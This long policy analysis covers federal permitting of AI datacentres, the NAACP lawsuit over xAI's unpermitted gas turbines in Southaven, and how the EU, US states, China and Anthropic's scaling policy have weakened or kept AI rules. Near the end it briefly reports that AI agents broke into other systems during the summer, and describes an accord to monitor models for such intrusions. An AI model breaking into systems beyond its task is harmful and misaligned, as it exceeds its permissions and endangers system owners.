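The order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) covers datacentres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work, including training and inference. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

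These tests hardly matter for datacentres, because a site must exceed 100 megawatts to count as a datacentre project. The order therefore gives little support to Data Center Frontier's idea that a national security label could help a datacentre that is too small to qualify. The label could help a short power line or a modest transformer factory, since the order sets no minimum size for those. The order's list of power sources covers gas turbines, coal, nuclear, geothermal and anything else that can run steadily on demand, but not ordinary wind and solar farms.

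Most of the order's environmental provisions concern NEPA. Agencies had ten days to list which of their existing categorical exclusions might suit these projects, so that other agencies could use them too. The White House Council on Environmental Quality would then help agencies write new ones.

The order's boldest provision concerns federal funding. NEPA already exempts financial aid when the agency providing it has too little control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes that an agency lacks this control if the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. Under the president's reading, a $10 billion datacentre could therefore receive $4.9 billion in federal grants without a NEPA review. Congress's 2024 law for chip plants would have allowed $1 billion for a project of that cost. A court asked to apply the order's presumption would start from NEPA's text, which doesn't mention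 50%, so a developer relying on that threshold would be taking a legal risk.

Other parts of the order are more conventional fast-tracking. Qualifying projects can get a coordinated federal timetable under FAST-41, a 2015 law, and a public online dashboard tracks their progress. Wildlife agencies are to hold one consultation covering the next ten years of common construction work, instead of starting again at each federal site. The Army had 180 days to consider whether datacentres needed their own general permit for filling wetlands. The order also directed EPA to rewrite regulations that slow these projects, including those under the Clean Air Act.

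The hypothetical developer with 700 acres of private farmland would gain very little from these provisions, since it might not need a NEPA review anyway. The order doesn't mention zoning, and it leaves the state in charge of the air permit. It directs the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and other support, but only from funds that Congress makes available.

The order revoked one that President Biden had signed six months earlier. Biden had also offered federal land for AI datacentres, but he wanted developers to match their electricity demand with new clean power and to meet security requirements. Trump kept the offer of land but dropped most of the conditions, though his order makes a general reference to security on military bases. This is nearly the reverse of what the Institute for Progress had proposed, which was to grant permits in exchange for security.

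### Announcements on federal land

The order could have the most effect on federal land, where local zoning doesn't apply. It directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites to developers, and it lets the Defense Department lease spare land on its bases through a competition. It sets deadlines for lists, guidance and reviews, but none for signing a lease or opening a datacentre.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department asked companies in April 2025 for advice on developing AI infrastructure on its land, and alongside the July order it announced that it had chosen four sites: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and Paducah in Kentucky. Paducah has strong grid connections because the government used to enrich uranium there, which took enormous amounts of electricity. In October 2025 the Air Force invited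 proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases.

None of these steps was an approval. By choosing Paducah, the department signalled that it would welcome a datacentre there, but a company still had to win the competition and sign a lease, officials had to finish a NEPA review, and somebody had to secure a power supply. On ordinary public land, which the Interior Department manages, the developer usually starts by applying for a lease or a right of way. An application is even weaker evidence than a government announcement that a datacentre will be built, because a developer can file one before it has a customer or an electricity supply.

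Construction comes after all this, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest private sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation. If selection and review at Paducah took only a year from July 2025, a datacentre built at that speed would open around the middle of 2028. Federal land was therefore never likely to add much training capacity by December 2026. The largest site in operation, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, isn't on federal land. So we can't yet judge from the federal sites whether the order works, and the first serious test of the national security argument involved a private gas plant in Mississippi.

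### The turbines at Southaven

xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI, runs a datacentre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Much of the dispute concerns the electricity, which comes from gas turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company installed them between August and December 2025, according to the complaint summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. By April 2026 there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and none had an air permit.

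Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it didn't need a permit for its turbines. The turbines sat on trailers and would stay for no more than 12 months, so the regulator considered them mobile and temporary. It later gave some of them another five months because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

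The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, disagreed with the regulator on behalf of people who live near the plant. Its lawyers gave xAI, the state and EPA notice of the suit on 13 February 2026 and filed it on 14 April. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice for some of these suits so that the government can act first, but neither the state nor EPA took xAI to court.

The NAACP asked for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day, payable to the US Treasury, and an order to stop the turbines until they had permits. On 6 May it also requested a preliminary injunction to stop them while the case continued. By then the site had 33 turbines, which the NAACP said could together emit 2,507 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, and the American Lung Association had already given the counties on both sides of the state line failing grades for smog.

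### The Justice Department's argument

On 15 June the federal government asked to join the case as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP, and then to have it dismissed. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the Clean Air Act lets the government intervene in a citizen's suit at any time, and that anyone who intervenes by right becomes a full party. Under the federal court rules, a plaintiff can drop a case until the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment, and xAI had done neither. On this reasoning, the government could become a plaintiff and end the whole case even though the NAACP objected.

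The department also argued that the NAACP was trying to enforce federal law on the government's behalf, because the penalties would go to the Treasury, and that Article II of the Constitution gives that job to the executive branch. Courts prefer to interpret statutes to avoid constitutional problems, so the department said the judge should read the right to intervene as including a right to dismiss.

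A 2023 Supreme Court decision gave the department some support by letting the government drop a fraud case that a whistleblower had brought. But such whistleblowers sue partly in the government's name, and the fraud statute expressly allows the government to dismiss a case over their objection. The Clean Air Act has no equivalent provision, though it lets the government block a citizen's suit by bringing its own case first and pursuing it diligently. *Quick Takes*, from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), points out that the department hardly explained how this rule could become a power to prevent enforcement altogether.

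The motion also came with a declaration about Grok, xAI's family of models, from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said the government version was one of only three models suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks, and had features that no other frontier model offered. By his account, it had enabled American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran. He added that limits on energy or spare computing power would severely affect many of the tools that military and civilian staff use.

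This security claim is more concrete than most made about the race with China, because it concerns a model that the armed forces already use. It is weaker as a defence of these particular turbines. Unlike training, running a finished model doesn't require one enormous datacentre, so the military might be able to run Grok elsewhere. And if Grok is one of three suitable models, the Pentagon could use the other two, even if it would lose some features.

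The department told the judge that she shouldn't weigh any of this. Its reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case", it said, because courts don't review decisions about when to enforce the law. It relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, but that ruling leaves neighbours free to sue when an agency won't, and the department wanted to end that freedom. If it had won, the government could have stopped a suit against a steel mill as easily as one against a datacentre, without citing national security.

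Paddison (2026), in *Trump's Justice Department urges court to throw out pollution lawsuit*, quotes Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School, who observed that the Justice Department didn't dispute the NAACP's allegations. Erika Kranz of Harvard wrote that the government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue for dismissal.

EPA's position had also shifted. In January it said that turbines like these were not exempt from the rules on stationary sources, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. In July, after the NAACP argued that only the head of EPA had the right to intervene, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin endorsed the motion, E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* reported.

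Mississippi also supported the motion, warning in a letter to the court that shutting down the turbines would immediately disrupt the state's economy. The federal government, the state government and the company all wanted the turbines to run, but the NAACP could still sue.

### Judge Brown's rulings

In September the government appealed before the judge had ruled, arguing that the judge's delay amounted to a refusal. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, declined to pause the case because there was no ruling yet to review.

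On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the NAACP's suit. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* quotes her conclusion that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act gives the United States that right. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when federal and state officials chose not to enforce the law. She also said she did not consider the government's national security concerns relevant, partly because the government had asked her to decide the case without examining its reasons.

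After the ruling, the government had until 23 October to file a formal statement of its claims if it wanted to take part in the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). It filed a cross-claim against the NAACP on the last day. News reports, including Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), described this as the government suing the NAACP. It was technically a suit, but the government sought a declaration rather than damages. It asked Brown to declare that it could dismiss the NAACP's suit, four days after she had ruled that it couldn't, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The cross-claim mainly preserved that question for an appeal.

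A week later, on 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The company had argued that its turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. She ruled that a turbine on a trailer was not a "mobile source" under Mississippi's air quality plan. On the constitutional point, she wrote that people who bring citizen suits act in their own name and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves, so they don't exercise the government's executive power.

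Unless a higher court disagrees, the two rulings rule out the explanation that xAI and the state had given for running the gas turbines without permits. The court still has to decide whether xAI broke the law and what it would owe. The state's letter may still help xAI when the court considers penalties, since the company can say that it did what its regulator told it. Brown accepted that the company had been properly informed of the regulator's view, but she wasn't bound by it, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*.

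An appeal could change the result. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) says that the two decisions raise important questions for a higher court. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reports that on 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal before the rest of the case goes ahead. The government's chances are better than Brown's firm language suggests. The Justice Department's motion quotes Edith Jones, a Fifth Circuit judge, who has already written that the Act allows citizen suits only with the government's consent. But she wrote that in dissent, so most of her colleagues had not adopted it.

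### How delay helped xAI

xAI kept running the turbines through all of this and added more. There were 33 in May and 59 in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and 69 by October. As the number of turbines grew, the NAACP's estimate of the plant's potential, not measured, emissions rose to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

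The judge had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for 24 August but still hadn't ruled on it at the start of November. No ruling had been reported when the government asked to appeal at the end of that month, nearly seven months after the NAACP requested the injunction. xAI could have started and finished a frontier training run in that time.

The government lost, but its involvement added to the delay. When it announced in May that it might intervene, the judge gave it and xAI until 15 June to file their arguments. The government's motion then took another 126 days to resolve. Delays like this can make even a weak legal argument worth making if the party it supports is free to carry on in the meantime.

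The fines are too small to change this calculation. The 27 turbines in the complaint averaged about 18 megawatts each. By the Institute for Progress's figures, leaving the chips at a one-gigawatt site idle wastes about $1.3 billion a month, so idling the chips that one such turbine can power would waste roughly $800,000 a day. The maximum penalty for one violation is $124,426 a day. Even if the court treated every turbine as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for each, the fines would be less than a sixth of the cost of switching the turbines off. This comparison is rough, because xAI's chips differ from those in the institute's example and the company could have found some of the electricity elsewhere. But the numbers would have to be very different for the fines to be a deterrent, so only an injunction would stop the turbines.

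xAI had done something similar at its first Memphis site, where it ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said had no permits, then removed 20 and got permits for the other 15. It now says that the 69 temporary turbines at Southaven will be gone by July 2027. A permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant will replace them, and Mississippi approved 41 turbines for it in March 2026. If that schedule holds, the temporary plant will have operated for about two years, and even if the NAACP wins an order to shut it down, the order could come after the turbines have been removed.

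Delay can therefore work as a kind of override. Mississippi decided that its permit rule didn't apply, and the federal government backed that decision on security grounds, but neither changed the rule. While the courts considered whether the two governments were right, xAI got nearly everything a waiver would have given it. A formal waiver would also have protected it from penalties and a sudden shutdown, but a year or two of delay may be enough for a company in a hurry to train its next model.

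Delay favours whichever side gets what it wants while the dispute continues. At Southaven that was xAI, though in zoning fights it is usually the neighbours. Officials who want to speed up AI training could therefore achieve a lot by changing what is allowed while a decision is pending, as EPA's proposal to let companies start some construction before they have an air permit would do.

Mississippi's regulator did enforce some rules. In July its inspectors found that xAI's subsidiary had begun construction in Southaven without permits to control polluted rainwater, and in August the agency told the company that it would seek the maximum fine of $25,000 a day at each of two sites. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the company expects to pay as much as $6.1 million. The company is spending $20 billion on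 a datacentre in Southaven. After Brown's second ruling, the agency said that it was not a party to the NAACP's case and that her order didn't bind it, but it promised to ensure that its policies followed the law once the litigation was over.

### Counting the local opposition

Most opponents of datacentres go to their county board long before any turbines start running. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts the projects that opponents block or delay. It found $64 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months.

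Opponents had blocked $18 billion of the first $64 billion in projects and only delayed the other $46 billion. The dollar values come largely from developers' announcements, and a developer can announce a $10 billion campus before it has a tenant. Local opposition may also be only one reason a project stalls, alongside a missing grid connection or the loss of a customer. A count based on public reports of disputes misses projects that went ahead without one, so it can't be used to calculate the share of datacentres that opponents stop.

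A "blocked" project isn't always blocked for good, either. The Stokes County commissioners changed their minds twice in 2026, so a count made in the summer would have listed a project as defeated that by autumn had been approved and faced a lawsuit. The total also includes refusals after which the developer built in another county, even though these only delayed construction for the country as a whole.

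These dollars are also hard to convert into computing power. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $63 billion over four years, most of it for chips. At that price, the Climate and Community Institute's total of $156 billion for 2025 would come to about 2.5 gigawatts, or a couple of large campuses. If the announced values cover mainly land and buildings, the same money would represent several times that capacity, a substantial share of national construction.

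The counts do show that opposition has become common and organised. The first Data Center Watch report found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. In a 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a datacentre near their home. People often object to a nearby building that they would accept elsewhere, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans oppose AI datacentres in general. Local objections still matter, because county commissioners answer to the people who live nearby.

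Some resistance comes from states as well as counties. Texas has long been one of the easiest places to build, yet in 2025 it passed a law that lets the grid operator cut off new users of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. A pause on grid approvals, like the one in Texas, doesn't depend on residents attending a meeting, and it can affect many more projects than a county vote because a single operator runs the grid for most of the state.

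### What federal land can avoid

A lease on a military base or at Paducah removes the county's vote, the veto opponents have used most effectively, but it leaves most other vetoes in place and adds a new one.

| Obstacle | On private land | On leased federal land |
|---|---|---|
| County zoning | The board has to approve | Doesn't apply |
| NEPA review | Only if the project needs federal money or a federal permit | Applies, though the executive order may shorten it |
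| Air permit | State or local agency decides | Still needed |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator decide | The same |
| Power lines and gas pipes off the site | State approval and agreements with landowners | The same once they leave federal land |
| Lawsuits by neighbours | Over zoning, state law, air and water | Over air and water, plus the lease and the NEPA study |

State and local power over datacentres on federal land varies by site. On some old military bases, the federal government has exclusive authority, and most state laws passed after it gained that authority don't apply. Elsewhere, a state can often enforce its environmental rules on a private company that leases federal land. A county that can't zone a base may still own the waterworks that the datacentre needs, which restores some of its bargaining power.

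Political opposition can also stop a project on federal land. Opponents of the MX missile shelters won even though the government already owned much of the land. But a datacentre is a much smaller imposition, so most members of Congress would probably find complaints about one easier to ignore.

The NAACP could have brought much the same case if xAI had put its turbines on an Air Force base, because the Clean Air Act covers private companies there too. The quickest federal sites are likely to need their own generators while they wait for a grid connection. Their developers would not have to deal with zoning, but they would still need an air permit, and neighbours could sue if a developer started the turbines without one.

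## Whether competition weakens rules on AI models

Governments and companies have weakened several rules on AI models since 2023, mostly by postponing dates and narrowing duties. Fear of a foreign rival was rarely the only reason, and lawmakers added new rules in the same period. One might have expected model rules to give way more easily than datacentre rules, because they have no equivalent of the neighbours who object to Southaven's turbines.

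### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

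The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and governments' slow progress in setting up national authorities. They also mention competitiveness, but as a reason for joint standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and product safety law.

Competitiveness played a larger part in the politics. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, starts with Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, which warned that excessive regulation can hold EU companies back "compared to other blocs". The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) presents the proposal as part of a plan to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) reports that the Commission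 acted after pushback from Big Tech, and that it had already watered down some environmental laws after complaints from business and the US government.

BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, denied in its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) that Brussels was "yielding to external pressure" and said European business owners had long wanted these changes. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), also thought it an exaggeration to say that Washington was now setting Europe's rules. Foreign competition probably explains why the Commission was looking for rules to cut, but the missing standards better explain why it picked these ones, since companies can't follow unfinished standards.

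The savings are also small. The Commission estimated that its changes would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of it from dropping a duty to make sure staff understand AI. Delaying the high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Savings of this size, spread across the European economy, are unlikely to affect where anyone trains a frontier model.

Parliament and the member states then scaled back some of the Commission's proposed relaxations. They kept a softer version of the staff training duty and a shorter version of a registration requirement that the Commission wanted to abolish. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest, but the legislators set fixed dates instead. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which the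 Commission hadn't proposed. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and Brussels delays the rules again, lack of preparation will be a much less convincing excuse.

### The European rules that reach frontier developers

The Omnibus left the main duties on frontier models in place. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for "a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe". Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model,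 including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

On 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk rules were originally due to start, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model.

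The EU AI Act's rules on models apply directly to the companies in the race, so if competition were removing model rules in general, these should have been among the first to go. Their survival is some of the best evidence against that forecast. The evidence is limited, though, because Europe has few frontier developers of its own and the rules mostly burden American ones. The Act also never covered systems used only for military or national security purposes, so few of its rules stood in the way of the kind of rivalry Aschenbrenner has in mind.

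### Washington against the states

American politicians name the rival much more openly. Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws invoked China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip the ban from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted with the majority once he had lost. An attempt to put a similar ban in that year's defence bill also failed.

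President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The order begins by saying that the United States is in a race with its adversaries, and that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. Its other objections are that states could create fifty different sets of rules and that some laws might push models into giving untrue answers. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

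The industry relies more on the complaint that companies face fifty sets of state rules than on competition with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It claims that federal pre-emption of state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a Washington panel that companies need one consistent standard, which they would want even if China had no AI industry.

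A year after the order, the White House had achieved little in law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the order, the March framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and notes that none is a statute. The lack of a statute also weakened Truman's position in *Youngstown*, and the Senate's vote weakens the White House's position further.

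Federal pressure may still have worked in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, and the state had already delayed it once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change the state would have made anyway. The original law also had little to do with training frontier models.

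Proposals in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws now include more concessions. The 2025 ban offered the states no federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override certain state laws for only three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require the leading laboratories to undergo an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

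In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is stricter than the federal one. Industry would still face much of the patchwork of state laws it wanted to abolish. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

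Trahan is in a stronger position because Democrats won both chambers in November. But their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Pre-emption divides Republicans too, though. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, wants Washington to handle national and international risks and leave states free to govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

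### What the states passed

While federal politicians argued, the states with the most influence over AI developers wrote rules for them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report safety concerns and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

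New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order and despite its threat of a federal lawsuit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both laws are weaker than the bills that came before them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Opponents had warned that developers would leave California, but Newsom's main objection in his veto message was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people use them. New York's legislature had voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable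 risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Hochul's version dropped the prohibition and cut the top fine to $3 million. It follows California's law closely, as the companies wanted if there had to be a law.

Some of what the legislators gave up has since returned. Illinois now requires safety audits, and new Californian laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked the governor to veto it. The state laws have lasted partly because governors and state legislators can win votes by regulating AI. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and datacentres weighed heavily on their choice in November.

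### China's 2023 measures

China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Six more government bodies, including the economic planning commission and the science ministry, co-wrote the final version, which came out in July and was noticeably softer.

The most important change for AI training was to the scope of the rules, which in the draft covered research and development as well as use. The July measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model without following them. The draft also required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which is close to impossible for text collected from the internet. Under the final version, they need only take effective measures to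 improve accuracy. The draft gave developers three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content so that it wouldn't do so again. The final version still calls for retraining but sets no deadline.

The regulators also replaced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) with a reference to penalties in existing laws. This was hardly a concession, since the fine was too small to matter to a large company.

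China kept the rules its government cares about most. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and no service may generate content that threatens state power or the socialist system. China has since added other rules, including compulsory labels on AI-generated content.

The measures' stated aim is to balance development with security, and they don't mention a foreign rival. Officials were probably thinking about rivalry anyway. Chinese companies trailed OpenAI, the United States had restricted their access to chips the previous October, and later in April the Communist Party's Politburo called for more attention to developing general AI. But companies and legal scholars had also told the regulator that parts of the draft were unworkable, and the economy was weak. The softening fits a forecast that competition weakens rules on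 models, but a government with no rival might have made several of the same changes.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the clearest concession to competition, and did so without any change in the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

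Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. It also cited the lack of progress toward federal regulation, and said that measuring dangerous abilities had proved less clear-cut than it had hoped in 2023. Competition was therefore the main reason, but the competitors were mostly American companies. OpenAI had added a similar escape clause to its policy in April 2025, allowing it to relax safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

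The change supports one of the critics' main claims, that participants in a race find it hard to hold back alone. It also shows that a company can revise a voluntary promise as soon as the promise becomes hard to keep. The new policy kept the parts that don't require stopping, which are published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, after accidents in its own systems.

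### Rules that came from security fears

Governments cite security both to regulate AI companies and to leave them alone. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to make developers report any training run above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. International rivalry then helped to remove the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the White House said that its burdens threatened American technological leadership.

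Part of the idea came back in June 2026, when Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring interpret this as a reaction to the models' hacking abilities. The details remained unclear for months. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes an early August meeting at the White House, which officials called to clear up the confusion.

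The White House went further after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, during both training and use, for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would check it again, and an independent board committee would oversee both.

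Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. They "will aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by the end of January too.

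Companies that want to avoid a law with penalties may prefer an accord without them. The accord could still have practical effect, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice and already has an open investigation into several AI companies. But antitrust law could discourage companies from carrying out the accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

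The pressure for these rules came mostly from accidents at American companies. Security fears can therefore lead to rules on AI models, but this case is little evidence that fear of China in particular does. Every time Trump has explicitly invoked the AI race, he has argued for fewer rules.

### What was cut and what was kept

| Case | Main stated reason | Part played by foreign rivalry | Weakened | Kept or added |
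|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Omnibus, 2026 | Late standards and authorities | In the background | Starting dates, staff training, registration | Testing and reporting for general-purpose models; new bans |
| Federal action against state laws, 2025–26 | The race with adversaries, and fifty sets of rules | Central for the White House, less so for industry | Colorado's testing duties | Reporting laws in California and New York; audits in Illinois |
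| China's measures, 2023 | Balancing development with security | Unstated but likely | Scope, accuracy duties, retraining deadline | Security assessments, registration, content controls |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Pausing alone would not help | Small; the main rivals were American | The pledge to pause | Risk reports and safety roadmaps |
| Biden's reporting order, revoked 2025 | Burdens on American leadership | Central | Compulsory reporting of large training runs | Voluntary government testing from 2026 |

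The rules that disappeared were often the ones that could have delayed a developer. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, China dropped its retraining deadline, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company can meet most of the surviving duties, such as writing a risk plan, testing a model and hiring an auditor, while it continues training. Under SB 53, the company largely decides for itself what its risk plan should contain.

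The comparison includes only rules that somebody wrote down. If legislators never proposed a licence for large training runs because they feared helping China, the comparison misses competition's greatest effect. No American state requires such a licence, and neither does the EU. The Commission can withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't stop a company from training one in Tennessee. This matters more to whether rivalry will clear the way for frontier training than the number of laws that survived, because rules on models put very little in its way to begin with. Whether those rules hold therefore matters far less to training than what county zoning boards decide.

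## How much regulation slows AI training

A year-long permit process does not delay a datacentre's opening if the developer would have spent that year waiting for something else. The time a government saves by removing a rule therefore depends on what else the developer is waiting for.

### The critical path

Suppose a developer needs an air permit that takes 18 months and a gas turbine that takes 60. If it can apply for the permit and order the turbine at the same time, it can switch on after 60 months. Abolishing the permit wouldn't change that date, because the turbine takes longer. But if the developer's lenders won't pay for a turbine until they see the permit, the project takes 78 months, and abolishing the permit would save 18 of them.

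A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Shortening a step on that path helps only until another chain becomes the longest. Suppose a developer has to wait 30 months for a turbine, and also needs a permit that takes 18 months before it can begin 24 months of construction. The permit and construction together take 42 months. Abolishing the permit would save only 12 months, because the developer would still have to wait 30 months for the turbine.

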